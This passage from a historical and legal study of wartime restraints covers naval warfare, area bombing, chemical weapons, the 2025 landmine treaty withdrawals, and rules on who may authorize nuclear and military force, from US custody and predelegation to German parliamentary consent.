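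In 1994 a group of naval officers and lawyers published the San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare. It holds submarines to the same rules as surface ships, but an enemy merchant ship loses its protection if, for example, it sails in a convoy with warships, helps to gather intelligence, carries military supplies, or has guns that could damage a warship. Many British freighters of 1939 would have lost their protection under these rules. The manual thus supplied much of the definition that the Washington conference had declined to write, but it protects fewer ships.

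Navies and armed groups have followed these rules unevenly. Iran and Iraq attacked more than 400 merchant ships in the Persian Gulf during the 1980s, many of them neutral. In July 2023 Russia said it would treat ships bound for Ukrainian ports as possible carriers of military cargo, and Ukraine answered with a similar warning about ships bound for Russian ports. The next month a Russian patrol ship fired warning shots at the freighter *Sukru Okan*, searched it and let it continue, much as the prize rules require. But Russian missiles have hit merchant ships in Ukrainian ports, and in November 2025 Ukrainian naval drones struck two tankers off the Turkish coast on their way to load Russian oil. The Houthi movement in Yemen has attacked more than a hundred merchant ships since late 2023 and sunk four.

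No navy since 1945 has fought a submarine campaign to cut off a country that depended on imports, so nobody knows whether the rule would now hold under the conditions in which it collapsed in both world wars.

### Why the ban on area bombing took until 1977

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in enemy hands, chiefly those under occupation, but barely restricts bombing. Britain and the United States had bombed cities on a larger scale than their enemies, and they expected to rely on bombers in the next war. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla, in *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules*, finds that the two countries led a group of Western states that worked behind the scenes in 1949, and again in the 1950s, to defeat Red Cross proposals to limit bombing. The historian Boyd van Dijk describes similar resistance in his history of the 1949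 conventions, *Preparing for War* (2022).

In 1956 the Red Cross drafted rules that would have forbidden an air force to treat a town containing several scattered targets as one large target. The rules would also have banned weapons whose effects, including radioactivity, could spread beyond the attacker's control. Governments that depended on nuclear weapons could not accept this ban, and the draft went no further after a Red Cross conference in 1957. In 1963 a Tokyo court applied the 1923 air rules, which had never been adopted, and found the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki illegal, but its judgment bound nobody outside Japan.

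As late as 1965 the U.S. State Department told its delegates to oppose any resolution that would limit American freedom of action in Vietnam. This position became harder to hold because colonies were becoming independent. By 1967 former colonies made up 45.5 percent of the members of the United Nations, where each state has one vote. Many of these states wanted to change the laws of war to protect fighters in wars of liberation and limit the weapons that Western armies used against them.

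At a human rights conference in Tehran in 1968, Seán MacBride, an Irish diplomat who led the International Commission of Jurists, arranged for India to propose a revision of the laws of war, with sponsors from several continents. Sixty-seven states voted for it and none against, with only South Vietnam and Switzerland abstaining. MacBride later said that the major powers were unhappy but "could not afford to oppose". By 1970 British officials had concluded that the movement for revision was too strong to avoid.

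The negotiations in Geneva took four sessions, from 1974 to 1977. Most states that spoke in the first session wanted strict prohibitions. Syria rejected any weighing of civilian deaths against military advantage, and Hungary said that the two could not be compared. The British and Americans thought no army could follow such rules. During the preparations, British delegates had rewritten a Red Cross draft to say that armies should "not", instead of "never", attack civilians. Hungarian and Yugoslav delegates told the British privately that the purpose was to make the rules so difficult to follow that war would be virtually impossible.

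Help came from the Soviet Union, whose delegates suggested private talks with the Americans in November 1974. The two sides met the following February. The Soviet Union had gained by publicly accusing the West of callousness, but strict rules would have bound Soviet forces too. Mantilla had no access to Soviet archives, so his account of Soviet motives is tentative. The evidence for the cooperation is strong, because American cables record it and the chief American negotiator, George Aldrich, acknowledged it in 1977.

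The Americans also held the post of rapporteur in the working group that drafted the rules on civilians. The group kept no verbatim record, so the wider committee learned of its debates from an American summary. Egyptian delegates, who were respected lawyers, persuaded other Arab and African states to accept compromises. In 1974, many of those states had already won what they wanted most, when the conference agreed to treat wars of national liberation as international conflicts.

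The resulting treaty, Additional Protocol I, bans deliberate attacks on civilians. It also bans bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target, which rules out the method of Bomber Command's 1942 directive. Its other rules leave more to the attacker's judgment. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" they expect. Mantilla uses the term "leadership capture" for the way reluctant powers took over the drafting. Britain and France had done something similar in 1949 with a rule on civil wars. They first opposed the rule, then led its drafting and left it ambiguous enough to exploit in Kenya and Algeria, according to a summary of his work by the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law (2020).

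The Vietnam War contributed less directly to the revision than its reputation suggests. Reports of American atrocities, especially of the My Lai massacre, caused an uproar in the United States, but Mantilla found no document connecting that uproar to the officials who handled the revision. Those officials worried more about captured Americans, whom North Vietnam refused to treat as prisoners of war. In 1972 General George Prugh, the U.S. Army's senior lawyer, still thought it "virtually impossible" to distinguish civilians from combatants. The war may nevertheless have influenced officials in ways they did not record, and it certainly gave other governments something to accuse the Americans of.

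Precision weapons probably did more to help armies obey the ban than to bring it about. Britain had turned to area bombing because its crews could not hit anything smaller than a town. In May 1972 American aircraft used laser-guided bombs to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived hundreds of earlier attacks. An air force has less to gain from burning a whole district when it can hit the bridge inside it. But British and American delegates were still calling strict rules unworkable two years later. Even in the 1991 war against Iraq, fewer than one in ten of the bombs dropped were guided.

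Britain ratified the Protocol only in 1998 and reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy made serious, deliberate attacks on its civilians. This reservation preserved the condition of 1939 in a treaty meant to abolish it. The United States has never ratified the Protocol. Russia is bound by it and has repeatedly struck Ukrainian cities since 2022. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The court's prosecutor had a clear rule to apply, which the Nuremberg prosecutors had lacked, but Russia has not handed anyone over.

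### Gas after the Geneva Protocol

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops on a large scale in 1983, and the following year it became the first state to use a nerve agent in battle. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks in March 1984, but the Security Council did not name Iraq as the user until 1986 and never punished it. The United States and several other governments wanted to prevent an Iranian victory. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed as many as 5,000 people. Iraq faced few consequences for using gas because Iran had little ability to reply in kind and outside powers had reasons to overlook the attacks.

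Iraq's success with gas gave other governments a reason to finish a stronger treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks, had reason to agree once the Cold War was ending. In 1990 they promised each other to stop making gas and to destroy most of what they had. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up even retaliation with gas once a worldwide ban took effect. American forces had just defeated Iraq without using gas, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a chemical attack.

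The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, it bans production and possession, so its members give up the threat of retaliation in kind. It also allows no reservations to its articles. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Almost every state has joined. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, bringing the total destroyed worldwide to more than 70,000 tons.

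Syria showed that inspectors can do little against a government that a major power protects. In August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by the American count. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Its forces then used chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the government, and Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. In 2018 the Convention's members empowered the OPCW to identify perpetrators itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

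In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed the riot-control agent CS in samples from the front in Ukraine. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS but bans its use as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say which side had used it. The United States accused Russia in 2024 of using CS and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence services made similar accusations in July 2025. Russia denies the accusations. If they are true, Russia has committed a less serious breach of the ban, using agents that mostly drive soldiers out of trenches, and has drawn much less attention than it would have by using a nerve agent.

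| Method | Who pressed for the later rule | Had the victors of 1945 used it? | Its military value when the rule was written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | Naval officers and lawyers restating older law | Yes | Unclear, because no navy had fought a similar campaign since 1945 |
| Area bombing | Former colonies, socialist states and the Red Cross | Yes, more than the losers | Beginning to fall as guided bombs appeared |
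| Gas | Most governments, including both superpowers by 1990 | Not on the battlefield | Low for the strongest armies |

The victors' conduct explains why a ban on bombing took so long, since the two states that had bombed the most were the ones blocking it. It does not explain the delay over gas, which the Allies had not used against enemy troops. They still kept large stocks for decades after the war, and a ban on possession became possible only when the superpowers decided they could do without gas. The bombing case shows that weaker states can force a rule on stronger ones before a weapon has lost its value, but the stronger states will then want to write exceptions into it.

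### The states that left the landmine treaty

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, went outside the United Nations in the 1990s after talks there stalled because any state could block them. In 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban, and 122 did so. Members of the Ottawa Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep these mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Proceeding without them gave the treaty a much clearer threshold than the bombing rules of 1977, but a member that borders one of them gives up mines its neighbour can still use.

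No state had withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty before June 2025, according to *Statement by the 22MSP President* (2025), which Ichikawa issued as president of the treaty members' meeting. Five states have now withdrawn. MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, gives the dates their withdrawals took effect.

| State | Formal notice | Exit took effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Worse regional security since they joined |
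| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The need to prepare for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Aggression by Russia and Belarus |

Russia's absence from the treaty was only part of the case for withdrawal. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) cited a growing military threat and the wish to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", but did not mention that Russia was outside the treaty. Finland's formal notice, published in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), does not name Russia. However, in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*, Stubb pointed to Finland's long border with a country that was not a party to the treaty and added, "We have seen how Russia wages war today."

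When Lithuania left a similar treaty against cluster munitions a year earlier, it had spoken more openly of its disappointment that its restraint was one-sided. In its notice, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), it recalled that it had signed early in the hope that every state in the region would follow.

Russia was already outside the landmine treaty when Lithuania joined in 2003 and when Finland and Poland joined in 2012, so its absence alone cannot explain why they left in 2025. After 2022 they thought a Russian invasion was more likely, and they had seen what mines could do in one. Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted by Global Rift, said that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". In the repeated game, the restraint was a small disadvantage to these states while they did not expect to fight, and a much larger one once they did.

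Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty stayed. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) counts 162, after Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. This is weak evidence that one-sided restraints survive a threat, because most of the 162 are nowhere near Russia. The members that border Russia are a better test. Before the exits there were seven, excluding Belarus, which is Russia's ally. Five left, Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty, and only Norway kept its obligations in full. The seven decisions were not independent, since four of the defence ministers acted together and Finland followed within weeks, but the contrast with the rest of the membership is still very large.

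The same five states have made a different choice about gas and remain in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Western governments accuse Russia of breaking it. They face the same enemy in both cases, so threat alone does not decide whether a state drops a restraint. Mines are cheap and suit an army defending a long border. Gas would add little to that defence and would bring much more disgrace. This supports the view that a restraint fails when a threat makes the forbidden weapon look useful.

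So far, the withdrawals have done more to restore the option of using mines than to bring back their use. Finland will store its mines and lay none in peacetime. Paweł Zalewski, a Polish deputy defence minister, told the Associated Press (in a report carried by WTOP) that Poland would deploy them only under a "realistic threat of Russian aggression". But the old restraint also meant having no mines to lay. Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border* reports that Poland finished destroying its stockpile in 2016 and now plans to make new mines. Lithuania expects to order tens of thousands of mines or more, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention*.

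The treaty's exit clause probably encouraged these states to move early. A withdrawal takes six months, and if the state is then at war, it does not take effect until the war ends. A government that thinks it may need mines therefore has to leave while still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, had missed that chance, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. That December the other members replied that the treaty allowed no suspension (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). In their final report, they expressed "regret" over the five lawful exits and called them a setback. New Zealand, also speaking for four Latin American states, said that the text was not strong enough on this point.

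The United States had never joined the ban, but for decades it had mostly followed it. Abramson found one use since the 1990s, in Afghanistan in 2002, and no transfers until it sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. On 2 December 2025, while the members were meeting in Geneva, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the policy that had confined American use to the Korean peninsula. His directive lets senior regional commanders decide where and when to lay mines designed to disarm themselves after a set time.

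## Rules on who may authorize force, and why reciprocity supports them less

Hegseth's landmine directive changed where American forces could lay mines and who could approve their use. An enemy would discover the change in location when its soldiers reached a minefield, but it would probably never discover the change in who gave approval, because the mines would look the same either way.

Unlike the limits of 1939, which covered what one side did to the other, a rule on who may authorize force covers how one side reaches a decision, so the enemy has little power to enforce it.

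### Why the threat of retaliation drops out

The soldiers gassed with chlorine at Ypres knew at once what Germany had done, and their governments could later do the same to German soldiers. If a state that requires two officers to approve each air strike reduces the number to one during a war, the enemy still sees the same aircraft and bombs. It may notice that strikes come faster, but better radios would have the same effect. Any harm comes from the strikes themselves, and the second officer might have approved all of them. The enemy benefited from the delay while the old rule was in force, but it can loosen its own approval rules in return only if it has any.

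In Axelrod's illustration, a state gets 5 points (T) in a period when it alone breaks the rule, 3 (R) when both sides keep it and 1 (P) when both break it. With a weight (w) of 0.9 on the future, keeping the rule is worth 30 points, while breaking it is worth 14 if the enemy retaliates permanently. If the enemy never finds out, the state gets 5 points in every period, and the breach is worth 50. Because the larger payoff repeats, the state then does better by breaking the rule whenever T is greater than R, whatever the weight on the future.

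Most real cases lie between certain detection and none. Let q be the chance, after each period, that the enemy detects the breach and drops its own rule for good. The value of breaking the rule, V, is then

V = T + w[(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − w)].

Keeping the rule is at least as good when R/(1 − w) ≥ V, which rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)].

| Chance of detection per period (q) | Smallest w if retaliation hurts (P = 1) | Smallest w if it hardly hurts (P = 2.5) |
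|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.998 |
| 0 | None is enough | None is enough |

A very patient government can therefore keep a rule even if its enemy can only occasionally check compliance. But the right-hand column probably fits approval rules better, since a state loses less when its enemy drops a required signature than when its enemy uses gas. If the enemy never had such a rule, it cannot retaliate by dropping one, and the calculation gives no reason for restraint.

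Something else has to deter the breach. A leader may fear that a subordinate will start a war without permission. Courts or legislators may punish a leader who ignores the rule, and allies may close their bases. If these risks and penalties reduce the payoff by c in each period, an unseen breach yields T − c, and the rule holds when c is at least T − R. In the illustration, c would have to be at least 2. Mutual pledges with inspection would instead raise q.

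For an approval rule, T − R is mainly the military disadvantage of delay, which grows as warning times shorten. Shorter warning times should therefore lead leaders to abandon slow rules or pay for faster ways of keeping the same control. The approval rules for American nuclear weapons are a good test because the Soviet Union put pressure on them for four decades. But no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so the record covers only preparation for nuclear war.

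### Civilian custody, 1946 to 1967

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave American nuclear weapons to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, so the armed services would have to get the bombs from it before they could use them. The president could order a transfer at any time, so the arrangement restrained the military but did not give the Commission a veto over the president.

The military wanted the weapons at once. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes the dispute. Officers argued that crews had to handle a weapon to trust it, and that authority should run "straight and clean" from the president to the fighting units. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. In July 1948, a month into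 the Soviet blockade of Berlin, James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, asked Truman to hand the weapons over. Truman refused, citing public policy, the link between custody and research, and the world situation. In private, he had said that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb, according to Forrestal's diary.

Civilian custody then disappeared in stages. Truman let the services hold bomb casings without nuclear cores in 1950, and the following April he sent a few complete weapons to Guam. The Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, learned of that decision afterward. In 1955 Eisenhower let the services keep smaller weapons but left those above 600 kilotons with the Commission, which had to post civilians at bomber bases and on warships. This proved impractical at sea. From the autumn of 1956 the Commission instead appointed the ships' captains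 and base commanders as its custodians, even though the rule was meant to check those same officers.

Eisenhower ended even that arrangement in 1959 for weapons already with the forces. By 1966 the Commission held only about 6 percent of the stockpile, in storage sites that the military ran, and it proposed to give up that share too. The transfer in 1967 eliminated 36 jobs and saved $293,000 a year. By then, according to the official history, the time for operational decisions had fallen "from hours to minutes".

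The historian Alex Wellerstein reports in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein 2012) that civilians held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953. By 1961, the military held 90 percent of about 18,000. Civilian custody ended gradually rather than through a single decision, much like Britain's move to bombing whole towns. Wellerstein attributes the change partly to the Soviet threat, but also to later commissioners who fought less hard for civilian custody and to bombs whose cores could no longer be removed. He warns against treating the design of the bombs as an outside cause, because engineers could have kept the cores separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

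The Soviet Union influenced all this without breaking any rule of its own. Its bomb and missiles made delay more dangerous. It had no way to reward the United States for keeping warheads in civilian hands, and it would have welcomed the resulting delay.

### Permission in advance

Civilian custody determined who held the weapons, but Eisenhower also had to decide who could order their use if an attack killed him or cut him off. He chose predelegation, which gives a commander advance permission to use a weapon if he cannot reach higher authority in time. Under a 1956 policy paper, reproduced in *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (Wellerstein 2020), only the president could grant authorization "given in advance".

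Eisenhower first gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons against bombers over the United States, then approved broader guidelines in May 1957. The detailed instructions took about three more years. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower tightened successive drafts. In June 1958 he objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". The final instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States and major assaults on large American forces abroad or at sea, and the authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or his successor. For forces abroad, the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attack, so if a Soviet army had overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander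 in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Dulles expected the instructions to leak and worried that allied governments might then demand limits on nuclear use or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Allies could have responded as Dulles feared only if they had known about the instructions. The first published references to them appeared in the early 1980s, more than twenty years later.

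Eisenhower's predelegation, which let some commanders use nuclear weapons without a further order from him, fits poorly with the idea that leaders guard their own control. He gave up some control over each decision so that the weapons could still be used on his authority if a single attack on Washington prevented him from giving orders. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtained many of the documents on predelegation, finds that presidents accepted almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers but tried to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

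Kennedy left the instructions in force and Johnson renewed them in March 1964. By 1968 they called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one of the two countries had made it. On 14 October 1968 Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended a change, and Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, told him, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved new instructions the next day. They allowed a limited reply against the country responsible and required a conventional response to a conventional attack.

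*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012), which published the record of that meeting, mentions no Soviet concession in return. The United States had tightened an approval rule while its rival's arsenal was growing. If competitive pressure were the only influence, we would expect the opposite, but a larger Soviet arsenal also made a mistaken all-out strike more disastrous. As of 2012, the public still did not know whether predelegation continued in any form.

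### Locks for the weapons, one voice for the order

American weapons in Europe raised a different fear, that an allied pilot might take off with them without permission. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft on alert with American bombs attached. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Harold Agnew, a physicist on the tour, asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. When the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

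Agnew also suggested an electronic lock that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code. Kennedy and Bundy halted further shipments of weapons to the allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do: stop a psychotic individual, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available equipment could stop a psychotic individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops in a crisis. Kennedy chose the widest of the five programmes offered. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces.

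The military disliked the last part. At a secret hearing in September 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer warned that a device developed in haste could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, troops would have weapons they could not use. The chairman, Chet Holifield, had wanted locks to protect against a "Colonel's Revolt" in an allied country, but saw no need for them on weapons entirely in American hands. His committee had also found one base that relied on local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

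Wiesner had anticipated the objection. Any level of command could hold the codes, and in an emergency the president could release them to the officers guarding the weapons, which would restore the existing readiness. The lock therefore gave the president control with much less delay than civilian custody. This fits the prediction that leaders will look for faster ways to keep control, and it helps explain why the locks lasted while civilian custody did not.

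The United States was slow to install coded locks on nuclear weapons outside Europe. Bombers and land-based missiles at home got comparable controls only in the 1970s, and the navy long relied on procedures that required several crew members to take part in a submarine launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later said that the air force had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. The air force has denied this. If Blair was right, commanders had defeated the rule's purpose while appearing to follow it, and Soviet leaders would have had no way to tell.

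The two-person rule guards against an individual acting alone by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second centre must also agree before the missiles launch.

No such rule applies to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) states that the president needs no agreement from military advisers or Congress to order a nuclear launch. General John Hyten, who later commanded the nuclear forces, told senators in 2016 that his job would be to give advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a command network of perhaps 250 systems, now under renovation, that still supports the president's authority. The safeguards stop anyone from firing without the president's order,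 and nearly all of them help carry out the order once the president gives it.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an air force officer training for missile duty, asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* (Bunk) quotes him as saying he had assumed that some check existed. The instructor asked him to put the question in writing. Hering wrote that he might one day have to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order", in a letter he later read aloud on Radiolab (2017). The air force took him off missile duty and forced him out.

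*Worried About POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?* (Kurtz, 2024) defends the present system by arguing that the country can rely on its officers' integrity. Officers do have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order. But a crew underground would know little about why the president had given the order, and Hering's treatment suggests that the air force did not want crews to ask. In 1974, by his own later account, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from Nixon, though he had no legal power to block one. Since 2016, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war, but none has passed.

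### Soviet control and what each side could see

Soviet leaders controlled their weapons at least as tightly, although no independent court or legislature could have forced them to. A civilian ministry stored the early warheads. From the late 1950s, a special directorate of the defence ministry guarded the warheads, usually apart from the units that would fire them.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 tested these arrangements. In September the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have let General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. The minister did not sign it, but Anatoly Gribkov, a general who helped plan the operation, later said that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had given Pliyev this permission orally. Whether or not he had, Moscow tightened control on 27 October,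 when delay could have done its troops the most harm, by forbidding Pliyev to use any nuclear weapon without its approval.

The United States could not have rewarded this restraint. McNamara, the secretary of defense during the crisis, learned only in 1992 that warheads for the short-range weapons had been on the island.

The Soviet Union also had to plan for the death of its leaders, and in 1985 it put into service a system called Perimeter. If the leadership activated it in a crisis and then stopped communicating, and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Perimeter dealt with the same danger as Eisenhower's instructions, and Soviet leaders also kept it secret. Western researchers described it publicly only in the 1990s. The similarity is good evidence that leaders under very different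 constitutions want much the same control over nuclear weapons. It also counts against reciprocity as an explanation, because neither side knew enough about the other's rules to respond when they changed.

Each side had an interest in the other's safeguards, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American precautions in a public speech, partly because he hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. The United States wanted these precautions for itself anyway, so he had no need to threaten to drop them.

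Recent pledges rest on a similar interest. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2025 an American representative told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that the United States would keep a "human in the loop" for actions critical to such decisions. The statement, quoted in *Nuclear command and control* (Kris Yotam wiki), also reaffirmed a commitment made with Britain and France. None of these pledges provides for inspection. Procedures are harder to verify than missile numbers because a government could change a procedure within hours of showing it to inspectors.

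### Vietnam targets and General Lavelle

The conventional bombing of North Vietnam provides a wartime test of these rules. From 1965 to 1968, commanders in the Pacific proposed targets, the Joint Chiefs reviewed them, and President Johnson decided on many of them over lunch with a few advisers, usually on a Tuesday. The advisers weighed each target's military value against the danger to pilots, the likely civilian deaths and the risk of a wider war.

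North Vietnam gave nothing in return for this procedure, which allowed it to keep supplies and aircraft in places that American pilots needed special permission to attack. The procedure still lasted three years because Johnson wanted to judge for himself how far he could go without bringing China into the war. He also guarded his control when he stopped Westmoreland's nuclear planning for Khe Sanh, which had advanced without his full knowledge, according to War on the Rocks.

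The strongest pressure on the procedure came from Washington. In August 1967 a Senate subcommittee under John Stennis held hearings at which senior officers complained about civilian control of targets. Johnson approved sixteen more targets on the day the hearings opened.

By late 1971 the regular bombing of North Vietnam had stopped, and American pilots there could attack air defences only if the enemy fired at them or tracked them by radar. The air force called this "protective reaction". Between November 1971 and March 1972, General John Lavelle, who commanded American air operations in Vietnam, sent out 28 missions to hit airfields, missile sites and other targets whether or not the enemy had reacted. When one crew reported no reaction, he said they could not report that, and airmen began to invent enemy fire for the official record.

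Hanoi knew that bombs were falling but could not tell whether Lavelle or Nixon had approved the strikes. The breach came to light because Sergeant Lonnie Franks, who had to help falsify the reports, wrote to his senator. The air force investigated, removed Lavelle and retired him at a lower rank.

White House recordings published in 2007 make it less clear that Lavelle was simply evading the president's rule. In February 1972 Nixon told his ambassador in Saigon that commanders could attack missile sites first and call it protective reaction. In June he said publicly that Lavelle had acted without authority. It is unclear how much of Nixon's private view had reached Lavelle, whose missions began three months before the February conversation. Nixon seems to have wanted a strict written rule and looser bombing, and keeping the written rule let him blame a subordinate.

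### How far the leader's interest explains the record

In these cases, a rule tended to last when it kept subordinates or allies from acting without the leader. The locks, the two-person rule and the president's sole authority all did this and survived decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union. Johnson's approval of targets also did this, and it lasted as long as his bombing campaign.

Civilian custody is the main exception, since Truman valued it for this reason and it still collapsed. The model accounts for that, because delay became more dangerous while locks and better communications offered a less burdensome form of control. Eisenhower's predelegation is a second exception, and the explanation for it is also reasonable. But two exceptions in so few cases raise the risk of explaining every outcome after the fact. If a rule's survival is the only evidence that a leader wanted it, the argument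 is circular. Truman's remark about the lieutenant colonel, Eisenhower's edits and Kennedy's halt to the shipments are better evidence because they don't depend on whether the rule survived.

These cases provide much less evidence about rules that would let someone else stop the leader. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly did not create such rules for nuclear weapons, so their rivalry could not test whether the rules would have lasted. A partial exception was an arrangement between allies. Starting in 1958, Britain accepted sixty American Thor missiles on the condition that both governments agree to any launch, and a British and an American officer each held a key. Britain could insist on this because the missiles were on its soil. The arrangement lasted until the missiles left in 1963, which is too short a time to prove much.

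### When parliament can refuse

Domestic politics provides the strongest evidence that a veto over a leader can last without the enemy reciprocating. In July 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces into military operations abroad. Under a 2005 law, the government states the mission, area, duration and maximum number of troops, and the Bundestag accepts or rejects the request as a whole. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later.

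Opposition parties and judges enforced the rule, not the enemies of those German forces. In 2003, just before the American invasion of Iraq, the government sent German crews on NATO surveillance aircraft over Turkey without a vote in parliament. A small opposition party, the Free Democrats, sued, and in 2008 the court held that the government should have sought parliament's approval. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was so unsure of his coalition that he tied a vote on joining the American campaign against terrorism to his survival in office. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed.

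The Bundestag has never refused a government's request. This could mean that the vote is a formality, or that governments ask only for what they expect to get. Schröder's narrow win and the detailed limits in the mandates support the second explanation, but nobody can count the missions that governments never proposed.

Elsewhere, similar vetoes have been weaker. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto in 1973, requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them, with a short extension for withdrawing troops. In 2011 Barack Obama continued operations in Libya past that limit, arguing that they did not amount to hostilities, and American courts have usually declined to settle such disputes. In Britain, only custom requires the government to seek Parliament's approval. Prime Minister David Cameron gave up plans to strike Syria in August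 2013 after losing a vote in the House of Commons by 285 to 272, but his successor, Theresa May, joined strikes on Syria in 2018 without asking Parliament first. Germany's veto is probably stronger largely because a court there is willing to rule against the government, though the country's history has also made its voters wary of military action.

German law makes exceptions to the requirement for prior parliamentary approval where delay would be most dangerous. In an emergency, the government may deploy troops first and seek the Bundestag's approval afterwards. In 2011 it flew civilians out of Libya with armed soldiers aboard, without a Bundestag vote before or after. The court accepted this in 2015 because the operation had ended before the Bundestag could decide. If Germany comes under armed attack and parliament cannot immediately declare a state of defence, the constitution treats one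 as declared from the moment the attack began.

Allies have also worried that a Bundestag vote could delay a joint NATO force. A commission led by former defence minister Volker Rühe studied the problem and in 2015 recommended keeping parliamentary consent while clarifying when the government needs it. German missions abroad have mostly been planned weeks ahead, against enemies who could not threaten Germany itself. No German government has yet had to wait for the Bundestag while a comparably strong enemy used the time to attack.

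## Human approval of automated weapons in current wars

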